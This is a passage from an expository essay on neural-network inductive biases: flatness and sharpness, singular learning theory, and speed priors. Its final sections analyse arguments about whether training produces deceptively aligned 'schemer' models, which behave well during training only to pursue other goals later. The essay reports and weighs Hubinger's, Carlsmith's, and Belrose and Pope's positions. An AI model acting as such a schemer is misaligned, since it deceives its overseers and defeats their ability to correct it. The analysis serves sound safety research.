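Paren's own experiments compare a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network. The task is noisy parity, in which the input includes a string of $d$ bits and the label indicates whether a hidden half of them contains an odd number of ones. The label is wrong with some fixed probability. Longer strings make the task harder because there are more possible halves: 252 for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20. Paren can set the error rate and string length separately, and so vary a feature's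 reliability without changing its complexity.

The transformers coped better with noisy labels and overfitted less, but they had trouble with long parities even when these predicted the label perfectly and data was plentiful. The perceptrons were more easily misled by noise, but they improved steadily on the complex parities as the data increased. Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. He cites consistent results from a 2026 study by Peters and co-workers, in which transformers' simplicity bias was so strong that one could construct datasets where they failed to learn from noisy data.

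Paren acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, his transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons. He also trained the transformers with a lower learning rate and used weight decay and dropout only on them. Both techniques are meant to reduce overfitting, so they might account for some of the robustness to noise.

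Slow training also accounted for some of the transformers' difficulty. A transformer trained on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps did better than one of twice the width trained on 240,000 examples for 20,000 steps. With 256 examples per step, the first trained on each example about 320 times and the second about 21 times. With the large datasets, even accuracy on the training examples stayed low. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the slowdown shrank but did not disappear. A prior over functions describes which solution a network favours among those that fit the training data, so it can't by itself explain why a network has not yet fitted that data.

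## Flat minima, stability and the volume of solutions

Sampling random weights is impractical for a large trained network, but researchers can measure how far its weights can move before its loss or behaviour changes. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Preferring flat minima is one form of the structural stability prior in Bricman's catalogue. The prior also covers disturbances to the steps of an algorithm or to the concepts in a model of the world, and Bricman compares an unstable solution to a pencil balanced on its tip.

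### What the techniques disturb

Several training methods disturb a network so that it learns to withstand the disturbance.

| Technique | What changes | Which change |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Hidden units switch off | A random one |
| Adversarial training | The inputs | The small change that raises the loss most |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | The weights | The small change that raises the loss most |
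| MAML, a method for fast adaptation | The weights | A few steps of further training |

SAM is the closest match to a stability prior over weights. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ up the loss gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Disabling a unit with dropout has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout also perturbs the weights, but not by a small amount. Adversarial training perturbs the inputs instead, and a network that tolerates altered inputs doesn't necessarily tolerate altered weights.

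Disturbing the weights at random works like a penalty. If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\rho^2$ for each weight, then for small $\rho$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] \approx L(w) + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(w).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace adds up the curvature over all the weights. The second term resembles the penalties that correspond to priors, but it can't strictly be a prior because $H$ depends on the training data. Flatness enters Bayesian inference differently, because an ordinary weight prior gives a wide region more probability than a narrow one when the prior density is similar in both.

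In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima generalise better because their weights can be specified less precisely and so have a shorter description. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives a geometric reason. At a sharp minimum, the boundaries between classes pass so close to training examples that a slight shift misclassifies them, while a flat minimum leaves a wide margin. Early experiments seemed to support the link between flatness and generalisation. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Nitish Keskar and co-workers, in which larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and error on new data, and a large 2020 comparison by Yiding Jiang and co-workers, in which sharpness measures correlated with generalisation better than any other kind.

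### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most measures of flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit outputs $v\max(0, ux)$. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss for positive $u$ is $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$, which is zero wherever $uv = 1$. The weights $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ therefore compute the same function and generalise equally well. But the largest curvature at these minima is $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Increasing $u$ further while keeping $uv = 1$ makes the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

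Measuring flatness by volume doesn't help. The weights with low loss form a strip along the curve $uv = 1$. The strip narrows as $u$ grows, but each tenfold increase in $u$ adds the same area, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around essentially every minimum has infinite volume, and they say the proof extends to deeper networks. They also examine Keskar's measure, the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. The first layer's weights can be shrunk, and the second layer's enlarged to compensate, until a step of that distance can set the first layer to zero. After that step, the network outputs a constant and its loss is usually high.

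The objection shows that sharpness measured in these ways can't determine how well a network generalises. Sharpness may still be informative about the networks people actually train, because ordinary training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily. In the two-weight model of Das and colleagues, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the balance between the layers. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima found by standard training, those that generalised well tended to be flatter.

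### Measures that rescaling doesn't affect

One reply is to disturb each weight in proportion to its size. If $u$ and $v$ change by fractions $a$ and $b$, the loss in the example becomes $\frac{1}{2}\big((1+a)(1+b)-1\big)^2$, which is the same at $(10, 0.1)$ as at $(1, 1)$. Jungmin Kwon and co-workers introduced this measure, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. Relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm are also unaffected by rescaling layers. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats all weight settings that differ only by rescaling or reordering hidden units as a single point. Some of the apparent flatness then comes from how the network represents its function.

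Even with these corrections, sharpness hasn't reliably predicted generalisation. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between sharpness and validation loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and datasets, including 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For the transformers, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several cases, sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data.

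*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared training methods from identical starting weights, with ten runs of each. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. A higher relative flatness value means a sharper minimum. The training accuracies come from adding the reported gap to the test accuracy.

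| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest and the least accurate. Even SAM, whose purpose is to find flat minima, made the network sharper by this measure. (On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM alone made it slightly flatter by the Fisher–Rao norm and also more accurate.)

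The augmented networks may look sharper partly because they fitted the training images less completely. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs drives both the loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero. This explanation is weaker for SAM alone, where training accuracy was still 100%, although the networks may have differed in confidence.

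A smaller experiment avoids the problem of comparing training methods. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, yet sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. When they randomised the labels instead, so that the networks had to memorise them, sharpness increased far more. They conclude that sharpness reflects how tightly the data constrain the boundary between classes, and that memorisation is only one cause of a tightly constrained boundary.

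*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation. Its evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. Preventing the network from becoming flatter hindered its shift from memorising to generalising. The two findings are compatible if flatness is informative about generalisation mainly among networks trained in the same way. Among Mason-Williams and colleagues' unregularised networks, the flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, but this pattern did not appear in networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

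Sharpness also depends on the learning rate. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, so the steps overshoot by growing amounts if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-workers found that sharpness, measured as the largest curvature, often hovers around $2/\eta$ during full-batch training. A learning rate of 0.01 would then give a sharpness of about 200, and a rate of 0.02 about 100, whatever the network had learned. This fits Andriushchenko and colleagues' finding that sharpness tracks training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracks generalisation. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that at such learning rates the weights keep moving around a set of points, so the properties of any single point can't explain generalisation.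 They prove a bound, dependent on the curvature in every direction, on the worst generalisation gap within that set.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

Curvature describes only the second-order shape of the loss. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, measures volume instead. It applies to models in which many settings of the parameters give the same function, as in neural networks. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

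$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ usually has a small effect. A lower $\lambda$ means that the region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. Single-weight examples show what this captures:

| Excess loss | $\lambda$ | Range of $w$ at tolerance 0.0001 | Range at tolerance 0.00000001 |
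|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | ±0.01 | ±0.0001 |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | ±0.1 | ±0.01 |
| $0.000001\,w^2$ | 1/2 | ±10 | ±0.1 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the loss $w^4$ allows ten times the range that $w^2$ does, and the advantage grows as the tolerance tightens. The Hessian can't measure this difference properly, because the curvature of $w^4$ at zero is zero, as it would be if the weight had no effect. The third row shows a limitation of $\lambda$, which is the same for a weight with a very small effect on the loss as for one with a large effect. The loss $w^4$ allows a wider range than the loss in the third row only at tolerances below $10^{-12}$.

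If the Hessian has full rank, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. In the rescaling example, $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1 because only changes to the product $uv$ matter. It is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ because rescaling changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent, so this part of Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply to the learning coefficient.

### The free energy formula

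The learning coefficient determines how much posterior probability a solution gets. Let $\ell_n$ be the average negative log-likelihood on $n$ examples and $\varphi$ the weight prior. The posterior probability of a region $U$ around a solution $u$ is proportional to

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The free energy is $-\log Z_n(U)$, so lower free energy means higher posterior probability. Watanabe's formula for it is

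$$-\log Z_n(U) = n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda \log n + \text{lower-order terms}.$$

Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much less than $1/n$ contribute almost as much to the integral as the minimum does, while those whose loss exceeds it by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}$ times the volume at tolerance $1/n$, which is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the two main terms, $n\ell_n(u)$ and $\lambda \log n$.

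Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the formula to explain how the posterior can favour a simpler but less accurate solution. Suppose solution A has $\lambda = 50$, solution B has $\lambda = 100$, and B's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. Relative to A, B gains $0.001n$ from its accuracy and loses $50\log n$ to its complexity. The formula favours A up to about 670,000 examples and B after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could select a simple solution like A that the network's designers didn't intend, even though B fits the data better. They note that the theory describes the Bayesian posterior and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights the posterior favours.

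### What the weight prior still does

The prior $\varphi$ appears in the integral but in neither of the two main terms. If it is positive and smooth around the optimal weights, it multiplies the posterior weight of a region by a roughly constant factor, which adds a constant to the free energy. For example, if the optimal value of a weight is zero, making its Gaussian prior ten times wider adds about 2.3, whether there are a hundred examples or a billion. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the term $\lambda \log n$ rises from 2.3 to 10.4 over the same range, so the model's geometry increasingly outweighs the weight prior as data accumulate.

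There are several exceptions:

- If the prior is zero or infinite at the optimum, it changes $\lambda$ itself. For a loss of $w^2$ and a prior density proportional to $|w|^k$ near zero, $\lambda$ becomes $(k+1)/2$. A density that vanishes like $w^2$ therefore triples it, from 1/2 to 3/2.
- If two solutions have the same loss and the same $\lambda$ and $m$, the prior continues to affect the odds between them however much data arrives.
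- If engineers add a fixed squared penalty to the *average* loss, the implied prior narrows as the dataset grows. The log-posterior contains $n$ times the average loss, so the penalty also grows with $n$ and doesn't fade.

The constant can also be very large in a network with many weights. Suppose the squared weights of two solutions sum to 10,000 and 20,000. A standard normal prior then favours the first by 5,000 on the free energy scale. If the second has a $\lambda$ lower by 100, $\log n$ would have to reach 50 to offset this, which takes about $5 \times 10^{21}$ examples. The formula describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and a real dataset may be far too small for the prior to be negligible.

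### Estimates for real networks

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The usual estimator, from Edmund Lau and co-workers, starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes noisy gradient steps that keep returning to their neighbourhood. It then computes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big),$$

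where the average is over the sampled weights. The noise is set so that the samples follow a density proportional to $e^{-n\ell_n(w)/\log n}$ near $w^*$. For an excess loss of $w^2$ the formula gives 1/2, and for $w^4$ it gives 1/4, as it should. In a real network the result also depends on how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself at a chosen tolerance. This lets them account for weights with very small effects, as in the third row of the table above. They mostly measure changes in the network's output probabilities instead of its loss, so the network need not be at a minimum. Some neighbourhoods had infinite ordinary volume. For instance, some pixels in a set of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value. Measuring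 volume under a Gaussian prior makes it finite.

Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the trained weights, measure how far they can go in each before the behaviour changes too much, and average these distances raised to the power of the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a direction that is 10% longer than another counts about $10^{41}$ times as much. A practical sample almost always misses the few directions that dominate the average, so the plain estimate is usually far too small. They reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that optimisers such as Adam already store.

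"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" puts the chance of drawing a network that behaves nearly the same as the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, from the initial distribution at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This is equivalent to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of a full-precision number. The figure may be this high partly because the estimator tends to miss volume. Weights that grew large during training would also raise it, because they are improbable under the initial distribution. The comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute number. Networks that overfitted had smaller local volumes than networks that generalised well, and the volume tended to shrink as language models trained, which suggests that they were learning more complex behaviour.

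### Simple is not always short

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, has cautioned against assuming that a low learning coefficient $\lambda$ means a short program, even though the negative logarithm of a volume is a description length. His example is error correction. Suppose a program reads a stored bit wrongly with probability $w$. If its output depends on one reading, the squared error in the output probability is $w^2$. If it reads the bit three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong with probability about $3w^2$, and the squared error is about $9w^4$. The bit's contribution to $\lambda$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although the program with the vote is longer and slower. The instructions for the vote also add to $\lambda$, so voting lowers the total only if it protects enough of the program.

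*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum description length principle to construct a code whose description of $n$ examples is only about $\lambda \log n$ longer than one based on the true distribution. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say no one believes the second assumption holds for a network trained on CIFAR images. The code also gives shorter descriptions to distributions that occupy more of the weight space. The theorem therefore shows that low-$\lambda$ solutions have short descriptions in the network's own code, but leaves open whether they have short descriptions in a programming language.

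Urdshals and colleagues also measured how far they could compress Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount, and compared the results with estimates of $\lambda$. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, and for quantisation the relationship was linear over much of training. The researchers treat this agreement as an independent check on the estimates, since the true values for large transformers are unknown. But quantisation is itself a small change to the weights, so the two measures could agree even if neither tracked the length of the shortest description.

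## Speed priors and the argument over deceptive models

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program may need more steps than any computer could carry out, while a longer one produces the same output almost at once. A speed prior gives slow programs less probability. Some AI safety researchers are interested in such priors because a model that behaved well in training only to serve some other goal would need extra reasoning, which takes time.

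### Charging for running time

Leonid Levin's way of combining the two costs adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If a program $p$ takes $t(p,x)$ steps to output $x$, Levin's complexity is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\}.$$

Each doubling of the running time therefore adds one bit to a program's total. Suppose a 100-bit program takes $2^{40}$ steps (about a trillion) and a 120-bit program with the same output takes $2^{10}$ (about a thousand). The first is better by 20 bits if only length counts. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the running time brings the totals to 140 and 130 bits, so the second is better.

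Schmidhuber (2002) used the same idea to build a prior, which Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, later analysed. It starts from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $|p|$ gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so the 100-bit program finishes in phase 140 and the 120-bit program in phase 130. A program that first finishes in phase $i$ contributes about $2^{-i}$ to the prior, multiplied by a further $2^{-|p|}$. That last factor counts length a second time. Up to a constant factor, the result is

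$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum covers all programs that output $x$. The totals for the two programs are now 240 and 250 bits, so the original speed prior still favours the slow one. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that follows Levin's complexity directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

This makes the fast program about a thousand times as probable as the slow one.

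The guarantee for averaged predictors implies that penalizing slow programs reduces accuracy only slightly. If a 100-bit program generates a million bits in $10^{18}$ steps, a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ has a total log loss of at most about 160 bits, compared with 100 under the Solomonoff prior. For any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, the extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable. However, Filan and colleagues could only show that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ can be computed in exponential time and $S_{Kt}$ in doubly exponential time, and they proved that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

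A penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time is mild. In Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior, a program that simulates a universe for $2^{200}$ steps would receive a penalty of only 200 bits, which might not be enough to rule it out.

### Size, depth and the choice of machine

People use "speed prior" to mean several different things. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) includes priors over Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. These measures treat memorisation differently, for instance when a table stores the answers to a million possible inputs.

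| Measure | What it counts | Cost of a table with a million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Bits in the program | High, since the program must contain the entries |
| Running time | Steps on the slowest input, or on an average one | Low if the machine can jump to an entry |
| Circuit size | All gates | High, up to about a million gates |
| Circuit depth | Gates on the longest path | Low, about 20 selection steps, each halving the candidates |

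A strong enough penalty on time or depth therefore favours memorising the training data. Penalising circuit size has this problem less, because the number of gates is also a kind of description length. It still penalises long computations, since a circuit needs new gates each time it repeats an instruction, whereas a program can specify a million repetitions in a few bits. Hubinger points out that circuit size is also more practical, because it doesn't require a decision about how to trade time off against length. Turing machines do require one, because infinitely many of them stop within ten steps, so time alone doesn't define a probability distribution.

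Running time also depends on the machine, as *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* stresses. For example, checking whether a string reads the same backwards takes about $n^2$ steps on a Turing machine with one tape and about $n$ on a machine with two. For 1,000 symbols, this changes Levin's complexity by 10 bits. The difference grows with the length of the input, unlike the constant in the invariance theorem.

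Penalising time can also lead to bad predictions. Hubinger gives the example of modelling spheres that bounce around in a box. With 100 spheres, 4,950 pairs could collide. If the spheres mostly hit their close neighbours during training, a fast program will check only those pairs and fail once the spheres start to mix. A short program applies one rule to every pair. Hubinger's own reply is that more varied training data would include distant collisions, so a mixture of speed and simplicity might still do well.

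### Penalties on computation

Engineers have their own reasons to save computation. Adaptive computation time, which Bricman paired with the speed prior, penalizes a network for every extra pass through the same layers. With early exit, engineers attach output layers to several hidden layers and train the network to answer at the earliest output layer that suffices, so an easy input uses only part of the network.

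When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, engineers can subtract a penalty for each token from its training reward. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 point to the reward, and reasoning for 6,000 tokens instead of 2,000 raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%. The extra reasoning adds 0.1 points on average and subtracts 4,000 times the penalty per token, so it raises the average reward only if the penalty is below 0.000025 points. A larger penalty would make the model answer faster and less accurately.

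These penalties usually grow in proportion to the number of steps, while Levin's grows with the logarithm of that number. If the rest of the objective is a negative log-likelihood, a penalty of $\lambda$ per step corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$, whereas Levin's corresponds to $1/t$. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit to Levin's penalty, whether the increase is from a thousand to two thousand or from a million to two million. Under the proportional penalty, the second increase adds a thousand times as much as the first.

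The penalties also act on the average input, not the slowest one. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) suggests that written reasoning could create an average-case speed prior if training rewards the shortest reasoning that works on each input. But a penalty per token doesn't measure how the network uses its computation, because producing a token takes roughly the same number of operations whether they serve the task or something else.

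### Whether ordinary training favours fast computation

It isn't clear that training favours faster algorithms without such a penalty. A standard feedforward network does the same number of operations whatever its weights are, so gradient descent and a prior over weights have no faster settings to favour. Hubinger therefore describes speed in ordinary machine learning as more of a hard cap than a bias. An algorithm doesn't fit if it needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, but needing fewer is no advantage unless the spare layers can do something useful.

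Hubinger also argues that a strong speed prior would make networks generalise badly, citing double descent as evidence. As networks get larger, their error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which they can only just fit their training data, and then falls again. Choosing the smallest network that fits, in line with a prior based on size, would give a network near the peak. In the experiment he shows, on language models trained to translate, that size gave the highest test error on the graph. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior.

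This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment varied the width of the networks, and as a commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected, networks of equal depth take about the same number of sequential steps whatever their width. Hubinger notes in the post that networks of a given size perform about equally well across very different ratios of width to depth, so penalising depth might do little harm to performance. Double descent is therefore evidence against choosing the smallest network, which is one kind of speed prior, but only weak evidence about the others. Hubinger suggests testing his explanation by expanding the set of available models in order of simplicity instead of network size. If he is right, the peak should disappear.

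Hubinger also gives two informal arguments about what kind of bias suits the world, but reaches no firm verdict. Quantum mechanics has short laws but takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate, so it fits a simplicity prior better than a speed prior. Brains have a lot of memory and work slowly, so evolution may have favoured fast computations in the animals and people that a model has to predict.

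### How the case for deceptive models depends on a prior

Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned if it scores well in training only because this helps it towards some other goal, which it would pursue once it had the chance. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls such a model a schemer. The argument is over whether ordinary training is likely to produce one.

A deceptive model is assumed to behave in training exactly as a model with the intended goal would. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts of human preferences, we can't tell the two apart with more data of the same kind, so the outcome depends on which model the training procedure favours for other reasons.

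Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could score perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the intended goal, such as "whatever this person asks for", and works out the rest.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and treats good behaviour as a means to it.

The **counting argument** then runs as follows.

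1. Training is demanding enough that a model has to understand what it rewards in order to score well.
2. A model with almost any long-term goal could score well, provided it works out that good behaviour now will serve that goal later.
3. Only a narrow range of goals would lead a model to score well without such a detour.
4. Training is more likely to produce the kind of model that comes in more varieties.

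By this argument, training will probably produce a deceptive model. Carlsmith thinks much of the overall case for expecting schemers rests on some version of it. He prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason training would avoid it. He calls this a move "towards agnosticism rather than conviction".

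The **simplicity argument** replaces the count with a comparison of description lengths.

1. A capable model consists of knowledge about the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal.
2. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and the same planning procedure.
3. Their description lengths therefore differ only in the goal.
4. The shortest long-term goal takes fewer bits than the intended goal, or than a pointer precise enough to pick it out.
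5. Training favours models with shorter descriptions.

Hubinger expects the fourth premise to hold when the intended goal is complicated. If the goal were as simple as predicting text, the advantage might disappear.

The speed argument counts against deceptive models. A deceptive model has to work out that its own goal calls for good behaviour, and then work out what good behaviour is. A model with the intended goal can skip the first step. If training favours models that compute less, or if the model could have used the extra computation to score better, training should disfavour the deceptive model. Hubinger accepts that this is a real disadvantage for deceptive models but doubts that it helps much, mainly because he thinks strong speed priors generalise poorly.

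These arguments also assume that the outcome of training depends on a preference for certain finished models, not on the route training happens to take. The evidence for this is mixed. Hubinger cites experiments suggesting that the route matters, in which copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, did equally well on that data but very differently on other tests. He also cites contrary evidence from Mingard and co-workers, who found that gradient descent arrived at roughly the functions that randomly sampled weights would be most likely to produce. He leans slightly towards the view that the route does not matter, but gives a separate argument for expecting deception if it does. That argument depends on which abilities a model learns first, so a prior over finished models can neither support nor refute it.

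### Numbers versus bits

Counting goals and weighting them by description length can give different answers about which kind of goal is more probable. Suppose a billion deceptive goals ($2^{30}$) each take 40 bits to specify, and the only suitable aligned goal takes 20. If each goal has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, the deceptive goals together have weight $2^{30} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-10}$, about a thousand times that of the aligned goal. But if the deceptive goals take 60 bits each, their combined weight is $2^{-30}$, and the aligned goal is about a thousand times as probable. The number of goals is the same in both cases, so the fourth premise of the counting argument needs a claim about how fast a goal's probability falls with its length, as did the comparison between simple and complex functions in the experiments of Mingard, Rees and colleagues.

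Carlsmith tries to compare the simplicity and speed arguments numerically. He imagines a network that takes at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. He guesses that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. A model that understands people probably represents such concepts already, so having one as a goal might take even fewer additional parameters. He concludes that the speed penalty is probably larger than the benefit of a simpler goal, but describes the calculation as "very initial and hazy".

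The result depends on comparing percentages. Levin's complexity gives a very different answer, because 0.1% more running time adds only $\log_2 1.001$, or about 0.0014 bits. A goal description one bit shorter would outweigh that almost 700 times over. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, and if a model with the intended goal needed that many extra, and each took one bit to specify, the prior odds against it would be $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to one. Carlsmith's stronger point is that the difference may be far smaller than this upper limit, because both kinds of model need the concept of the intended goal to score well, and an aligned model only has to connect it to its planning. But even a few bits would exceed Levin's penalty for the extra running time. The speed argument therefore needs a much steeper penalty on computation than Levin's, or a loss of reward from the wasted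 steps.

The speed argument has other weaknesses. A model with memory could work out once that good behaviour serves its goal and store the conclusion, so that later it would only need to look it up. But Carlsmith notes that storing the conclusion would take up parameters, and that once a stored rule to do well in training drives the behaviour, gradient descent might keep the rule and discard the goal behind it. Another problem, raised by Hubinger, is that a speed prior on the outer model could produce a simplicity bias in the algorithm the model finds and uses. If the fastest way to solve a new task is to search for an algorithm, a fast search tends to stop at one that is easy to find, which is likely to be simple.

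The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues, more optimistically, that a mixture of the two priors would disfavour deceptive models if it penalised time heavily enough relative to length. The direction of the argument is plausible, but the right weighting depends on how many bits it takes to specify the intended goal and how many steps a deceptive model's extra reasoning takes, both of which are unknown. Because a network's running time is fixed, engineers would also have to build the time penalty into training.

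Small differences may not matter in practice. Carlsmith points out that a saving of 0.1% could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how early training stops. Whether it matters depends on whether training behaves like an optimiser that tolerates small differences or like a draw from a posterior. In a posterior, a 20-bit advantage gives odds of about a million to one, even if 20 bits is a negligible fraction of the model. Hubinger says that if the prior favours deception by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one, fairly modest changes to training might be enough to overcome this, but at 10,000 bits researchers might have to redesign training altogether. He says that nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

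### Indifference and the overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue against the step from "more varieties" to "more likely" by showing that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore many more ways to overfit, and by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that does.

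Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all the training examples right. A function chosen at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right. Yet trained networks do generalise to new sums, even though they can also represent functions that don't. As evidence that networks can represent such functions, Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

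Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If each face of a die is equally likely, each has a probability of one sixth. But if every orientation is equally likely, the die should usually land tilted on an edge or a corner. For networks, the principle gives different answers depending on whether one applies it to functions, goals or settings of the weights.

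Belrose and Pope consider a defence of the principle of indifference, taken from the philosopher Michael Huemer, that applies it only to the facts that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, one might be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions, and the parody argument about overfitting would no longer be analogous. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are not basic in this way. On their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and talk of a goal summarises the resulting behaviour. They also doubt that training would produce a planner that can take any goal, because keeping a planner that general uses capacity that could go to the task.

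Belrose later described the point about goals as a fallback, since rejecting indifference is enough to defeat the counting argument. That is true of the strict version. The point matters more for the simplicity argument, whose first two premises assume that a model's goal can be separated from its knowledge and planning. If the goal is spread over thousands of habits, comparing the description lengths of "gold coins" and the intended goal doesn't measure a difference between two networks.

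The hazy counting argument is harder to refute by analogy with overfitting. Belrose and Pope offer a hazy overfitting argument too and note that experience has since proved its conclusion wrong. But someone who had never seen a trained network could reasonably have given overfitting substantial weight. The success of deep learning shows that gradient descent is strongly biased towards functions that generalise. It doesn't show whether that bias favours deceptive models, because a deceptive model, as Hubinger defines it, also generalises perfectly until it has a reason to stop.

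### Counting settings of the weights

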